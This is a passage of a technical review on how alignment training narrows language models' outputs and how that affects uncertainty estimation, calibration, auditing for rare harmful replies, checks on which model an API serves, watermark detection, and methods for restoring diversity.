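*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) avoids the grouping problem by having models choose a whole number from a range and analysing the probability of each possible answer. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the choice in every pair of models, sometimes so much that the model always picked the same number. This supports the direction of Liu's finding. But the choice has no correct answer, so the result can't show whether the lost variety would have revealed errors.

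### Whether TruthfulQA is a fair test

TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, which models may repeat consistently with or without alignment training. Poor error detection on this benchmark may therefore be due more to the choice of questions than to the training.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested several uncertainty scores on TruthfulQA and compared them with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC of each.

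| Model | Alignment training | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | No | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | Yes | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy was weak on all four models, including the unaligned GPT-2 models, so it can fail on these questions without alignment training. But the GPT-2 models are much smaller and older than the aligned ones, so the table can't show whether alignment training made a difference. The experiment may also have favoured the probe, which judged right and wrong answers supplied with each question. Semantic entropy is computed from the model's own samples, so it gives one score per question rather than one for each supplied answer.

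Aligned models' samples are more informative on ordinary factual questions. In *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.70 on English trivia and 0.72 on Chinese factual questions for Qwen3-8B, and 0.75 and 0.77 for a Baidu model. Liu's data also include a better result, a semantic entropy score of 0.64 on TruthfulQA with answers of up to 200 tokens from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

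### Calibration before and after alignment

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled repeated answers from each model at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. They tested base and aligned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets.

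Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but aligned models were not reliably calibrated in any format. This is more direct evidence than Liu's that alignment training harms calibration, because it compares confidence with accuracy in both kinds of model.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its most likely answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some of that probability to other answers could lower its pretraining loss, and pretraining should already have made such easy improvements in a well-trained model. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so it doesn't create the same pressure to match probabilities to accuracy.

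This mechanism works only if the model can predict which answers it is likely to give before it writes the first token. Step-by-step reasoning makes that harder, because the answer depends on steps the model hasn't written yet. As the theory predicts, base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned this way. Some of the miscalibration in current chatbots may therefore come from reasoning, not alignment. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of the theory, and the rest relies on plausible assumptions and these experiments.

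The loss of calibration has been well known since OpenAI reported it for GPT-4 in 2023, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats it as a general effect of post-training. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured it in newer models on multiple-choice exam questions. They sorted answers into ten bands by probability and averaged the gap between probability and accuracy across the bands. The table gives this average, known as expected calibration error, in percentage points.

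| Model | Base | Aligned, plain prompt | Aligned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The error grew in every aligned model, mostly because of the training and only slightly because of the chat format. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points over the same training. These figures also apply to repeated sampling because, when the answer is a single letter and the temperature is 1, the share of samples with each letter approaches that letter's probability.

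A model can be badly calibrated and still rank its answers correctly. Suppose the most likely answer has a probability of 60% on one question and 90% on another, and training multiplies the log-odds of both by ten. The probabilities become 98.3% and almost exactly 100%. Anyone who can read them can still tell which answer is less certain. But ten samples will all agree on the less certain question 84% of the time, compared with 0.6% before training. Semantic entropy computed from those ten samples would distinguish the two questions with an AUROC of only about 0.58.

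Overconfidence is easy to correct when the scores still rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. Liu used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts token entropy into a probability of error, which cut the calibration error from 18 points to 2. The same correction can't separate unanimous answers, because they all have the same score, so it can only assign each one the group's average error rate.

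Training could also encourage a model's answers to disagree when they are wrong. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else gives a confident mistake the same score as an admission of ignorance. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a second reward. The model writes several answers to each training question, and right answers score higher when they agree with the others, while wrong ones score higher when they differ. If this works, right answers form one large group and mistakes scatter, which is the pattern that semantic entropy relies on.

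### Confident tokens, inconsistent answers

Liu found that token entropy still provided some information when the sampled answers agreed. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) reports the opposite for models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of models and benchmarks, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers, but the sampled answers often differed. In one example, a small Qwen model chose option D with a measured token entropy of zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits.

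Mudgal used this disagreement to decide when to pass a question to a larger model. This method was the most accurate of the seven tested in 13 of the 35 combinations. It failed for Gemma3-1B, which gave consistent answers even when they were wrong.

The evidence is weak. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and the token entropies are hard to reconcile with the samples. Mudgal writes that every token had a probability above 0.999. If that were true of the letter D in the example, the chance of drawing a different letter in three of five samples would be about 1 in 100 million. The entropies and the samples must therefore come from different distributions, perhaps because the prompts or software differed.

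The school mathematics results are better evidence that samples can reveal errors that token probabilities miss. Semantic entropy scored 0.871 there, and the average log-probability only 0.647, probably because averaging over all the tokens hides the one uncertain step where a solution goes wrong, while separate samples can reach different answers. Aligned models may be especially prone to giving different answers even when little randomness remains, since Cheng and colleagues found that variety in meaning rose more steeply with token entropy in aligned models than in base models.

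### Signals that do not depend on disagreement

Several other signals can help when all the samples agree, but most need more than the text of the answers.

| Signal | Answers needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | One | Token probabilities |
| Semantic Energy | Several | Logits |
| Hidden-state probe | One | The network's activations, and questions with known answers |
| Stated confidence | One, plus a follow-up question | Text only |
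| Reworded questions | Several | Text only |

Token entropy takes the least compute to measure. On the questions where Liu's ten answers agreed, it had an AUROC of 0.603, which is better than guessing but too low to rely on. Its AUROC also fell as models grew, from 0.62 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama to 0.49 for Qwen3-14B. On school mathematics it reached 0.724, but answer length did better, at 0.849, because wrong solutions tended to be longer.

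Ma and colleagues' method, Semantic Energy, uses logits because the softmax discards some of their information. For example, logits of 20 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 2. They argue that higher logits indicate a subject the model has seen more of in training. Their score for a group of answers is the negative of the average logit of the tokens the model chose, so a higher score means more uncertainty.

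On questions where all the samples agreed, Semantic Energy raised the AUROC from 0.5 to between 0.59 and 0.67. These questions matter because nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong in some datasets. But adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so standard training doesn't guarantee that the overall level of the logits reflects knowledge. The method therefore needs testing on each new model. Users who receive only probabilities also can't use it, because the level of the logits can't be recovered from probabilities alone.

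Probes perform best on misconceptions. Cho and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA across 11 models. Datta and colleagues found that classifiers trained on internal activations beat both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on four aligned models. So aligned networks still contain information about their errors that their samples don't reveal.

This advantage has limits. On three more conventional question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as using a probe, and the probability it gave to "true" had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA also transferred badly, scoring between 0.39 and 0.66 on other question sets, although training on several sets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for aligned models. Because Cho and colleagues tested supplied answers, their results may not carry over to answers that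 a model writes itself.

Asking a model how confident it is requires no special access, but alignment training also affects the confidence it states. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage for each of the four options in a multiple-choice question. The calibration error was 17 to 52 points for base models and 41 to 71 points for aligned models in chat format. On TruthfulQA, the model in Liu's test labelled 90% of its answers true, but 42% were correct.

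Presenting an answer in the prompt as the user's instead of the model's reduces this overconfidence. Models gave the same answer 16 to 27 points more confidence on average when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation than in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. The change cut the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points.

Users who see only text can also reword the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Changes in wording accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Ten samples from one wording can therefore miss disagreement that ten different wordings would reveal. Rewording will not expose a misconception that the model repeats under every wording.

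## Auditing a model by drawing many samples

An auditor who draws 299 replies has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them. If training cut the behaviour's frequency to 0.01%, the auditor would need about 30,000 draws for the same chance. But users would also see the behaviour a hundredth as often. Whether the audit has become worse therefore depends largely on whether users get replies from the same distribution as the auditor.

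Auditors draw many samples from a model to look for rare harmful replies, to measure the range of views or answers it gives, or to check whether a company selling access to a model is really running that model.

### The number of draws

If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that n independent replies all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

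For p = 1%, this gives 299. For small p, it is about 3/p.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and one harmless answer 99% of the time. For one-token answers, halving the temperature sharpens this distribution by squaring both probabilities and rescaling them. The harmful answer's probability falls to 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9801), or about 0.01%, so an auditor would need about 29,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

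The result depends on how the model divides the other 99%. If it were split evenly among 99 harmless answers, all the answers would be equally likely and squaring would change nothing. If it were split evenly among 9,900, the harmful answer would be the most likely one, and squaring would raise it from 1% to about 50%. A loss of entropy therefore makes a behaviour harder to find only when some other behaviour is more likely.

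Low entropy also does not make a clean audit less reliable. If an auditor samples 299 independent replies and none shows the behaviour, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its probability is below 1% for the prompts and settings tested. This holds for both base and aligned models.

### When users get the same replies

Suppose a company fixes every fault that 299 samples reveal, then releases the model and answers a million queries. The expected number of harmful replies from a behaviour with probability p is

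1,000,000 × p × (1 − p)²⁹⁹

| Probability of the behaviour | Chance that the audit misses it | Cases in a million replies, if missed | Expected cases after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0 | 100,000 | almost 0 |
| 1.2% | 2.6% | 12,195 | 311 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 10,000 | 495 |
| 0.33% | 37% | 3,333 | 1,228 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 102 | 99 |

Squaring lowers a behaviour's probability from 1% to 0.01%. The audit then almost always misses it, but the expected number of cases falls from 495 to 99. A behaviour that starts at 10% falls to 1.2%. The audit would have caught it at 10% but occasionally misses it at 1.2%, so the expected number of cases rises from almost zero to 311.

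Whatever training does to p, this damage can't exceed about 1,230 expected cases, the value at p = 1/300. That limit depends on the number of samples, not on the model's entropy, and doubling the samples halves it. So for most faults, an audit loses little when training makes the behaviour rarer for both auditors and users.

That is less reassuring when a single case would be a disaster. At a probability of 0.01%, a million replies will almost certainly include at least one case, just as they would at 1%. The expected number is a hundred, which a company might accept if the cases were rude replies but not if they were working instructions for a chemical weapon.

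### Other settings and other prompts

The argument fails if the behaviour becomes more common under conditions the auditor didn't test. In the two-answer example, doubling the temperature exactly reverses the squaring and brings the harmful answer back to 1%. An unusual system prompt or a very long conversation could also change its probability. The aligned Llama model that G. and Lindsey studied was far less predictable on web text than on its own chat replies, so an audit that finds nothing in short chats is weak evidence about how the same model behaves when it continues a long document.

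An auditor can cover more of these conditions by varying the prompts instead of drawing more replies to each. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 produces a harmful reply half the time and the others never do. With a budget of 1,000 replies, the chance of finding the fault is:

- 39% with one reply to each of 1,000 random prompts
- 9.5% with ten replies to each of 100 prompts
- 0.1% with 1,000 replies to a single prompt

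If every prompt carried the same risk, all three plans would do equally well. If the risk varies, new prompts are better, because a clean reply makes it more likely that the prompt is safe and that further replies to it would be mostly wasted.

When low entropy makes a model give almost the same reply to a prompt every time, one sample shows nearly everything the model will do with that prompt, so the auditor can use the remaining samples on new prompts. Varied prompts can therefore replace varied samples, as long as the auditor has plenty of different prompts to try.

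### Probabilities of replies that never appear

An auditor who can read a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of a particular harmful reply without drawing any samples. The auditor runs the model once on the prompt followed by that reply, then multiplies the probabilities of the reply's tokens. If the reply had a probability of one in a million, sampling would take about three million draws to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

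*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses such measurements to predict risks in deployments larger than the test. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the behaviour. This probability is negligible for most queries, so much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest, and a larger deployment will include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test.

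The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for 100,000.

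To test the forecasts, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, although the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A developer can use such forecasts as an early warning of a problem, but not as a precise estimate of its rate.

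Measuring the probability of one exact sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. But an auditor can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero with a hundred replies. If alignment training makes a behaviour too rare to measure by sampling, the auditor needs the model's probabilities to make a forecast, and companies often don't give these to outsiders.

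The exact-sentence tests included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. A comparison of each model with its base model could have shown whether alignment training makes forecasts less accurate, but the paper doesn't report one. It also doesn't test what happens when users' queries differ in kind from the test queries.

### Test prompts that repeat themselves

Auditors often have a language model write their test prompts, as in the forecasting experiments. If that model is aligned and keeps returning to the same few ideas, the earlier argument about users' risk doesn't apply, because users' questions don't come from that model.

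Suppose 1% of users ask about taking a medicine during pregnancy, and the model being audited answers such questions dangerously. If the auditor takes 299 prompts at random from real users, there is a 95% chance that at least one is on this subject. If a model writes the 299 prompts instead, and each has only a 0.01% chance of being on this subject, the chance falls to 3%, even though the risk to users is the same.

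In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves. They drew 50 responses from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They then compared the responses' embeddings on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

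Using several models to write the prompts may not solve the problem, because different models can give similar responses. The average similarity between different models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Responses to one request share a topic, a length and a style, which raises their similarity scores even when their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, pairs of responses with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The similarity between models is therefore not far above that of responses with different ideas. Still, pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times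 as often as pairs with different ideas.

Model responses still look strongly concentrated when ideas are counted directly. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. An auditor would need about 320 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a comparison that appeared in 7 of the 750 responses. No one has collected a matching set of human metaphors, and people might favour the river too.

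Schaeffer and colleagues also tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This nearly tripled one measure of variety in the embeddings, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance. An auditor who judges the variety of a set of test prompts by embeddings alone might therefore greatly overestimate how many situations the prompts cover.

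This evidence is indirect, because Jiang et al. and Schaeffer et al. studied ordinary requests, such as those for metaphors and advertisements, not requests for test prompts. It still gives auditors a reason to take prompts from past users or a beta test where they can, or to fix a list of subjects in advance and have the model write prompts for each.

### Measuring a range of views

An auditor who asks a model the same political question many times is measuring how often it gives each answer, so a narrow range of answers is a valid finding about the model. Estimating these shares takes fewer samples if the model usually gives one answer. The standard error of a measured share p is √(p(1 − p)/n), so estimating a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 384 replies if the true share is 50%, but only about 138 if it is 90%.

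Samples can mislead an auditor who uses them to infer what people think or what the model would tell other users. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether varied prompts could produce the variety found among people. They had models answer as 150 invented people, each with a different age, occupation, home town and other details, and asked each one twice which colour goes with a word such as "chalk". If two answers from one invented person differ as much as answers from two different people, changing the person has added no variety.

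The study compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In four pairs, both models had supervised fine-tuning, but only one also had preference training. The fifth pair was Llama 2 and its chat version. No model matched the variety among real people, and the models with preference training generally showed less variety than their counterparts. Changing the prompt can therefore only partly replace repeated sampling, because an aligned model may respond similarly to different prompts.

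### Checking which model an API serves

Many companies sell access to models through an API, which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. A dishonest provider could save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of well-known models and found inconsistent behaviour and, in some cases, signs of false claims about the model.

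Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare replies from the API with replies from a trusted copy of the model. For two replies to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token or character. The test statistic is

D = (average match within the trusted set) + (average match within the API set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal, and D should be close to zero.

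With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against altered models. These models were either stored at lower numerical precision or had a green-list watermark. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11. One flagged provider, Perplexity, seemed to serve a distribution with lower entropy than the original. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, its model gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while the trusted copy's samples varied.

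Low entropy can make this kind of test easier or harder. Gao and colleagues also tried a test that counts only identical replies, but long replies almost never repeat. Ten replies form 45 pairs, of which an average of 0.04 are identical at a collision entropy of 10 bits and about 11 at 2 bits. A lower-entropy model would therefore give such a test more matches to count. But if the advertised model and its substitute both always gave one identical answer to a prompt, no number of replies to that prompt could tell them apart. Gao and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so they do not directly compare the test's power on a base model and its aligned version.

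Differences between honest providers may be a bigger obstacle in practice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this test can give quite different results for two copies of the same model if they run on different software. Providers also choose their own temperature, system prompt and repetition penalties.

*API-TAIL* (2026) allows for such differences by setting the alarm threshold high enough that a range of legitimate settings don't trigger it. With thresholds set this way and 200 requests, neither an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test nor a second method ever detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. *DiFR* (2025) describes the second method as comparing each API reply with about 100 replies from a local copy.

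The test that *API-TAIL* proposes needs a local copy of the advertised model, which it uses to calculate the surprisal of each token in a reply. It subtracts the entropy at that step, adds up the differences, and divides the total by its standard deviation:

z = Σ (surprisal − entropy) / √(Σ variance of surprisal)

Before replies with z above 3 are counted, the temperature is set to bring the sum of the z scores as close to zero as possible, which removes shifts that affect every reply. At 10% substitution and 200 requests, the test detected the main substitute for Google's Gemma 89% of the time in short replies and 100% in longer ones. For Qwen, where the main substitute was the previous release, the rates were 33% and 69%. When that same release came from its developer's own platform, the test never detected it in the longer replies. Each honest provider of the standard type triggered false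 alarms at most 6.9% of the time.

When the advertised model is predictable, a token it rarely picks stands out more. Suppose the model has two options at each of 30 steps. If the likelier option has a probability of 99%, a reply with two unlikely tokens already scores above 3. If the probability is 90%, the reply needs eight unlikely tokens to score that high. Alignment training could therefore make a substitute model easier to notice, unless the substitute prefers the same tokens.

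*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) derives when low entropy helps and when it hinders detecting that a provider has changed its model. The method uses only the first token of each reply, sampled at a very low temperature. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises one token's logit by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%, which takes about 2,500 draws to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.05, it rises to 88%, which takes about ten. But if one token leads by 5 nats, it wins practically every draw at 0.05 both before and after the update, so the test can't detect the change.

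The auditor therefore needs prompts on which the top tokens are nearly tied. Chauvin and colleagues find them by sending random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different tokens. Their method matched the accuracy of tests that use the model's probabilities, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only text. Alignment training could make such ties rarer by widening the gaps between logits. Even so, Chauvin and colleagues found suitable inputs on most of the 131 commercial endpoints they tested, the majority of which presumably serve aligned models.

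## Restoring diversity, and conflicts between the three uses

Developers can restore much of the variety that alignment training removes. In one small model, a new training method recovered about 85% of the lost variety in stories, with almost no change in benchmark scores. But most of the measured gains are in stories, jokes and lists, where many answers are good, so they aren't evidence that a model's answers will vary again when the model is wrong. Watermarking, uncertainty estimates and auditing by sampling can also conflict, because they rely on the same randomness. If a watermark uses all of it, the model gives the same reply to a prompt every time, and sampling that prompt again can't measure uncertainty or uncover other replies.

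### Raising the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature increases entropy without further training. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, raising T from 1 to 1.5 changes them to 0.88 and 0.12 and nearly doubles the entropy, from 0.29 to 0.54 bits. By the 1/h² rule, a Gumbel watermark would then need less than a third as much text for detection.

Raising the temperature can make text incoherent because it gives unlikely tokens more probability. Suppose a tail of 50,000 other tokens shares 0.1% of the probability equally. At T = 1.5, their combined share rises to 25%, so about one token in four would be nonsense. Real tails are less even, and nucleus sampling would cut this one off, but *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) reports that high temperatures often produce incoherent text. The paper's alternative estimates how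 much entropy would follow each candidate token and adjusts the probabilities so that the output's entropy matches that of real text. Language models acting as judges preferred its creative writing and summaries to those from widely used sampling methods. The adjustment can lower entropy as well as raise it, so it won't always help a watermark.

Raising the temperature also adds little variety of ideas. When *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* did this with ordinary fine-tuned models, the stories got worse, and beyond a certain point they didn't become more varied. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changing the sampling settings or the prompt was not enough to undo the narrowing in book reviews and code. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) proposes that this happens because the network's internal states stay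 within a small region as it writes, and adjusting token probabilities can't reliably move them out. This fits G. and Lindsey's evidence that an aligned model fixes its topic before the first token.

In principle, raising the temperature can restore disagreement between samples that is more common when the model is likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, training multiplied the log-odds by ten and raised a probability of 60% to 98.3%. A temperature of 10 would bring it back to 60%, but a model writing whole sentences at that temperature would produce gibberish. Anyone with access to the logits can instead rescale only the logits of the competing answers, without drawing any samples. Neither approach works if training has changed which answer is more likely.

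### Changing preference training

The KL penalty in preference training has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = −H(π) + H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the entropy of the model in training, and H(π, π₀) is the average surprisal of its replies under the reference model. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply H(π) by a number α, so that a value above 1 rewards entropy more than ordinary DPO does. They call the method H-DPO. Its optimum is

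π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1/α) × exp(r(y) / (αβ))

This is the ordinary optimum with every probability raised to the power 1/α and rescaled, so α acts as a temperature on complete replies. Its effect can be small. In the earlier example where the first of three answers got 99% of the probability, α = 1.2 would lower that only to 97.6%.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, setting α to 1.2 raised entropy from 1.32 to 1.72. But the main gains in accuracy came from values below 1. With α = 0.9, the score on school mathematics rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, while entropy fell to 1.11. Setting α to 1.1 beat ordinary DPO on programming problems only when the model had more than 100 attempts at each. A developer who wants the first answer to be right therefore has a reason to choose an α below 1, which lowers entropy and so weakens a watermark.

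*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes the training pairs. For each prompt, DivPO samples a pool of replies and scores them with a reward model. It then takes the rarest good reply as the preferred one and the most common bad reply as the rejected one.

The first test of DivPO was to ask models for a random person's name, birthplace and job. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. When the models learned from new replies they generated throughout training, 8.5% of values were distinct after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. The paper calls this a 45.6% improvement, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the share was more than six times as high with DivPO. Quality scores did not fall, but this was an easy case because every correctly formatted reply counted as equally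 good.

When the task was to suggest five words for a story with a given title, DivPO's suggestions were 74.6% more varied than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower for quality. The gain shrank when the original Llama model turned the words into full stories. At the same setting, the stories based on DivPO's words contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's and were 2% lower in quality.

DivPO's effect on uncertainty estimates would depend on the reward model. If the reward model accepted only true answers, training would make false ones less common. If it also accepted a plausible false answer, DivPO could make that answer more common because it was rare. Samples would then disagree because of the reward model's mistake, not because the evidence was uncertain.

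Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, instead edit a finished model by strengthening the weights that matter more for creative prompts than for ordinary ones. In a study, 720 participants found the edited models' ideas more original and more surprising, by 0.36 and 0.43 standard deviations on average, but their suggested uses for everyday objects less useful. The researchers also found signs that creative and factual abilities share weights, so strengthening one could affect the other.

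### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling needs only a different prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but its most typical answer to a request for a distribution is a varied set. The user can also ask only for unusual replies, such as those with probabilities below 10%.

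In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of a direct request. For poems by Tülu 3 70B, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the score was 10.8% with a direct request and about 30% with verbalized sampling, two thirds of the base model's score. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

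Asking for probabilities as well as a list may add little. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The difference between the lists was larger for poems, which were rated 2.07 without probabilities and 2.39 with them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all possible answers worked at least as well as verbalized sampling. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities this way and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

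This kind of variety doesn't depend on randomness in the model's sampling. Even a model that wrote the same five jokes every time would seem varied if an app showed each user one of them at random. But a watermark would have no random token choices to influence.

The list doesn't reveal doubt either, because its five answers differ whether or not the model knows the right one. Only the stated probabilities could express doubt, and aligned models tend to overstate their confidence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude 4 Sonnet named US states with probabilities that closely matched how often each name appears in a collection of training text. Every state was a correct answer, so those probabilities reflected how common the names are, not how likely they are to be right.

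### Keeping the variety of pretraining

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* compared the variety of stories beginning "Once upon a time" written by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes. Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other features. Variety increased with model size among base models but decreased among aligned ones. Requesting several stories in one conversation increased variety but didn't close the gap between aligned and base models.

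The paper proposes separating the choice of subject from the writing:

1. During pretraining, short tags before each passage describe its topic, location, people and so on.
2. During fine-tuning, the example replies also have tags, but the model learns only from the replies. Its tags therefore stay as varied as they were after pretraining.
3. In use, the model writes its own tags and then a reply that fits them. Software removes the tags.

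In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the average entropy of the story labels was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which therefore recovered 85% of the lost entropy. At 1 billion parameters, it recovered 56%. Average scores on nine standard benchmarks differed by at most about 1.5 points at any model size.

The method's main drawback is that the tags must be present from the start of training. When the researchers started with an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model, they recovered only 23% of the loss, so the method offers little to a company with a finished model. The largest model they trained was also far smaller than commercial chatbots.

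A watermark might benefit less than the stories do, because the model makes its most varied choices in the tags, which the reader never sees. The visible text may then be more predictable than if the model had chosen its subject as it wrote. An uncertainty estimate would benefit only if different tags led to different answers. The paper suggests that tags for mathematics could name a proof strategy, which might lead to different answers, but leaves the idea to future work.

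### More wordings of the same mistake

Suppose a model always gives the wrong date for a treaty, and its replies have 5 bits of entropy, all in the wording. If a higher temperature raised this to 15 bits without changing the date or the length, detecting a Gumbel watermark would take about a ninth as much text. But ten samples would still give the same wrong date, so semantic entropy would stay at zero.

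More varied wording can even make an uncertainty estimate worse, because it will cause more false disagreements like those in the Canberra example, both on questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong.

### One key, one reply

A distortion-free watermark divides each token's entropy in two:

H(token) = entropy removed by the key + entropy left under that key

The detector can use only the first part, and anyone who repeats a prompt under the same key sees only the second. The Gumbel scheme leaves nothing for the second part. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same prompt and key always produce the same text. The scheme can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated phrase brings back the same random numbers.

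Suppose a model gives G12C as the target of sotorasib 60% of the time and G12D 40% of the time. Ten samples all give G12C under one watermark key and all give G12D under another. Each reply is a fair draw when averaged over keys, but ten replies under the same key are one draw repeated ten times. Semantic entropy would be zero on every question and could not detect any errors.

Even a watermark that uses little of the entropy can bias an audit by sampling. In the simplified textGrain example, a key that removes 12% of the entropy turns a 50% chance into 70% or 30%. Someone who drew a thousand replies under that key would measure one of those two figures instead of 50%.

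An auditor has a similar problem with a single prompt. If the prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, a Gumbel watermark makes it produce that reply every time under about one key in 1,000 and never under the others. An auditor would find nothing under most keys, however many samples they drew. The average risk across many different prompts is unchanged, though, so an auditor who uses a new prompt for each draw loses much less.

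### Restoring variety with several keys

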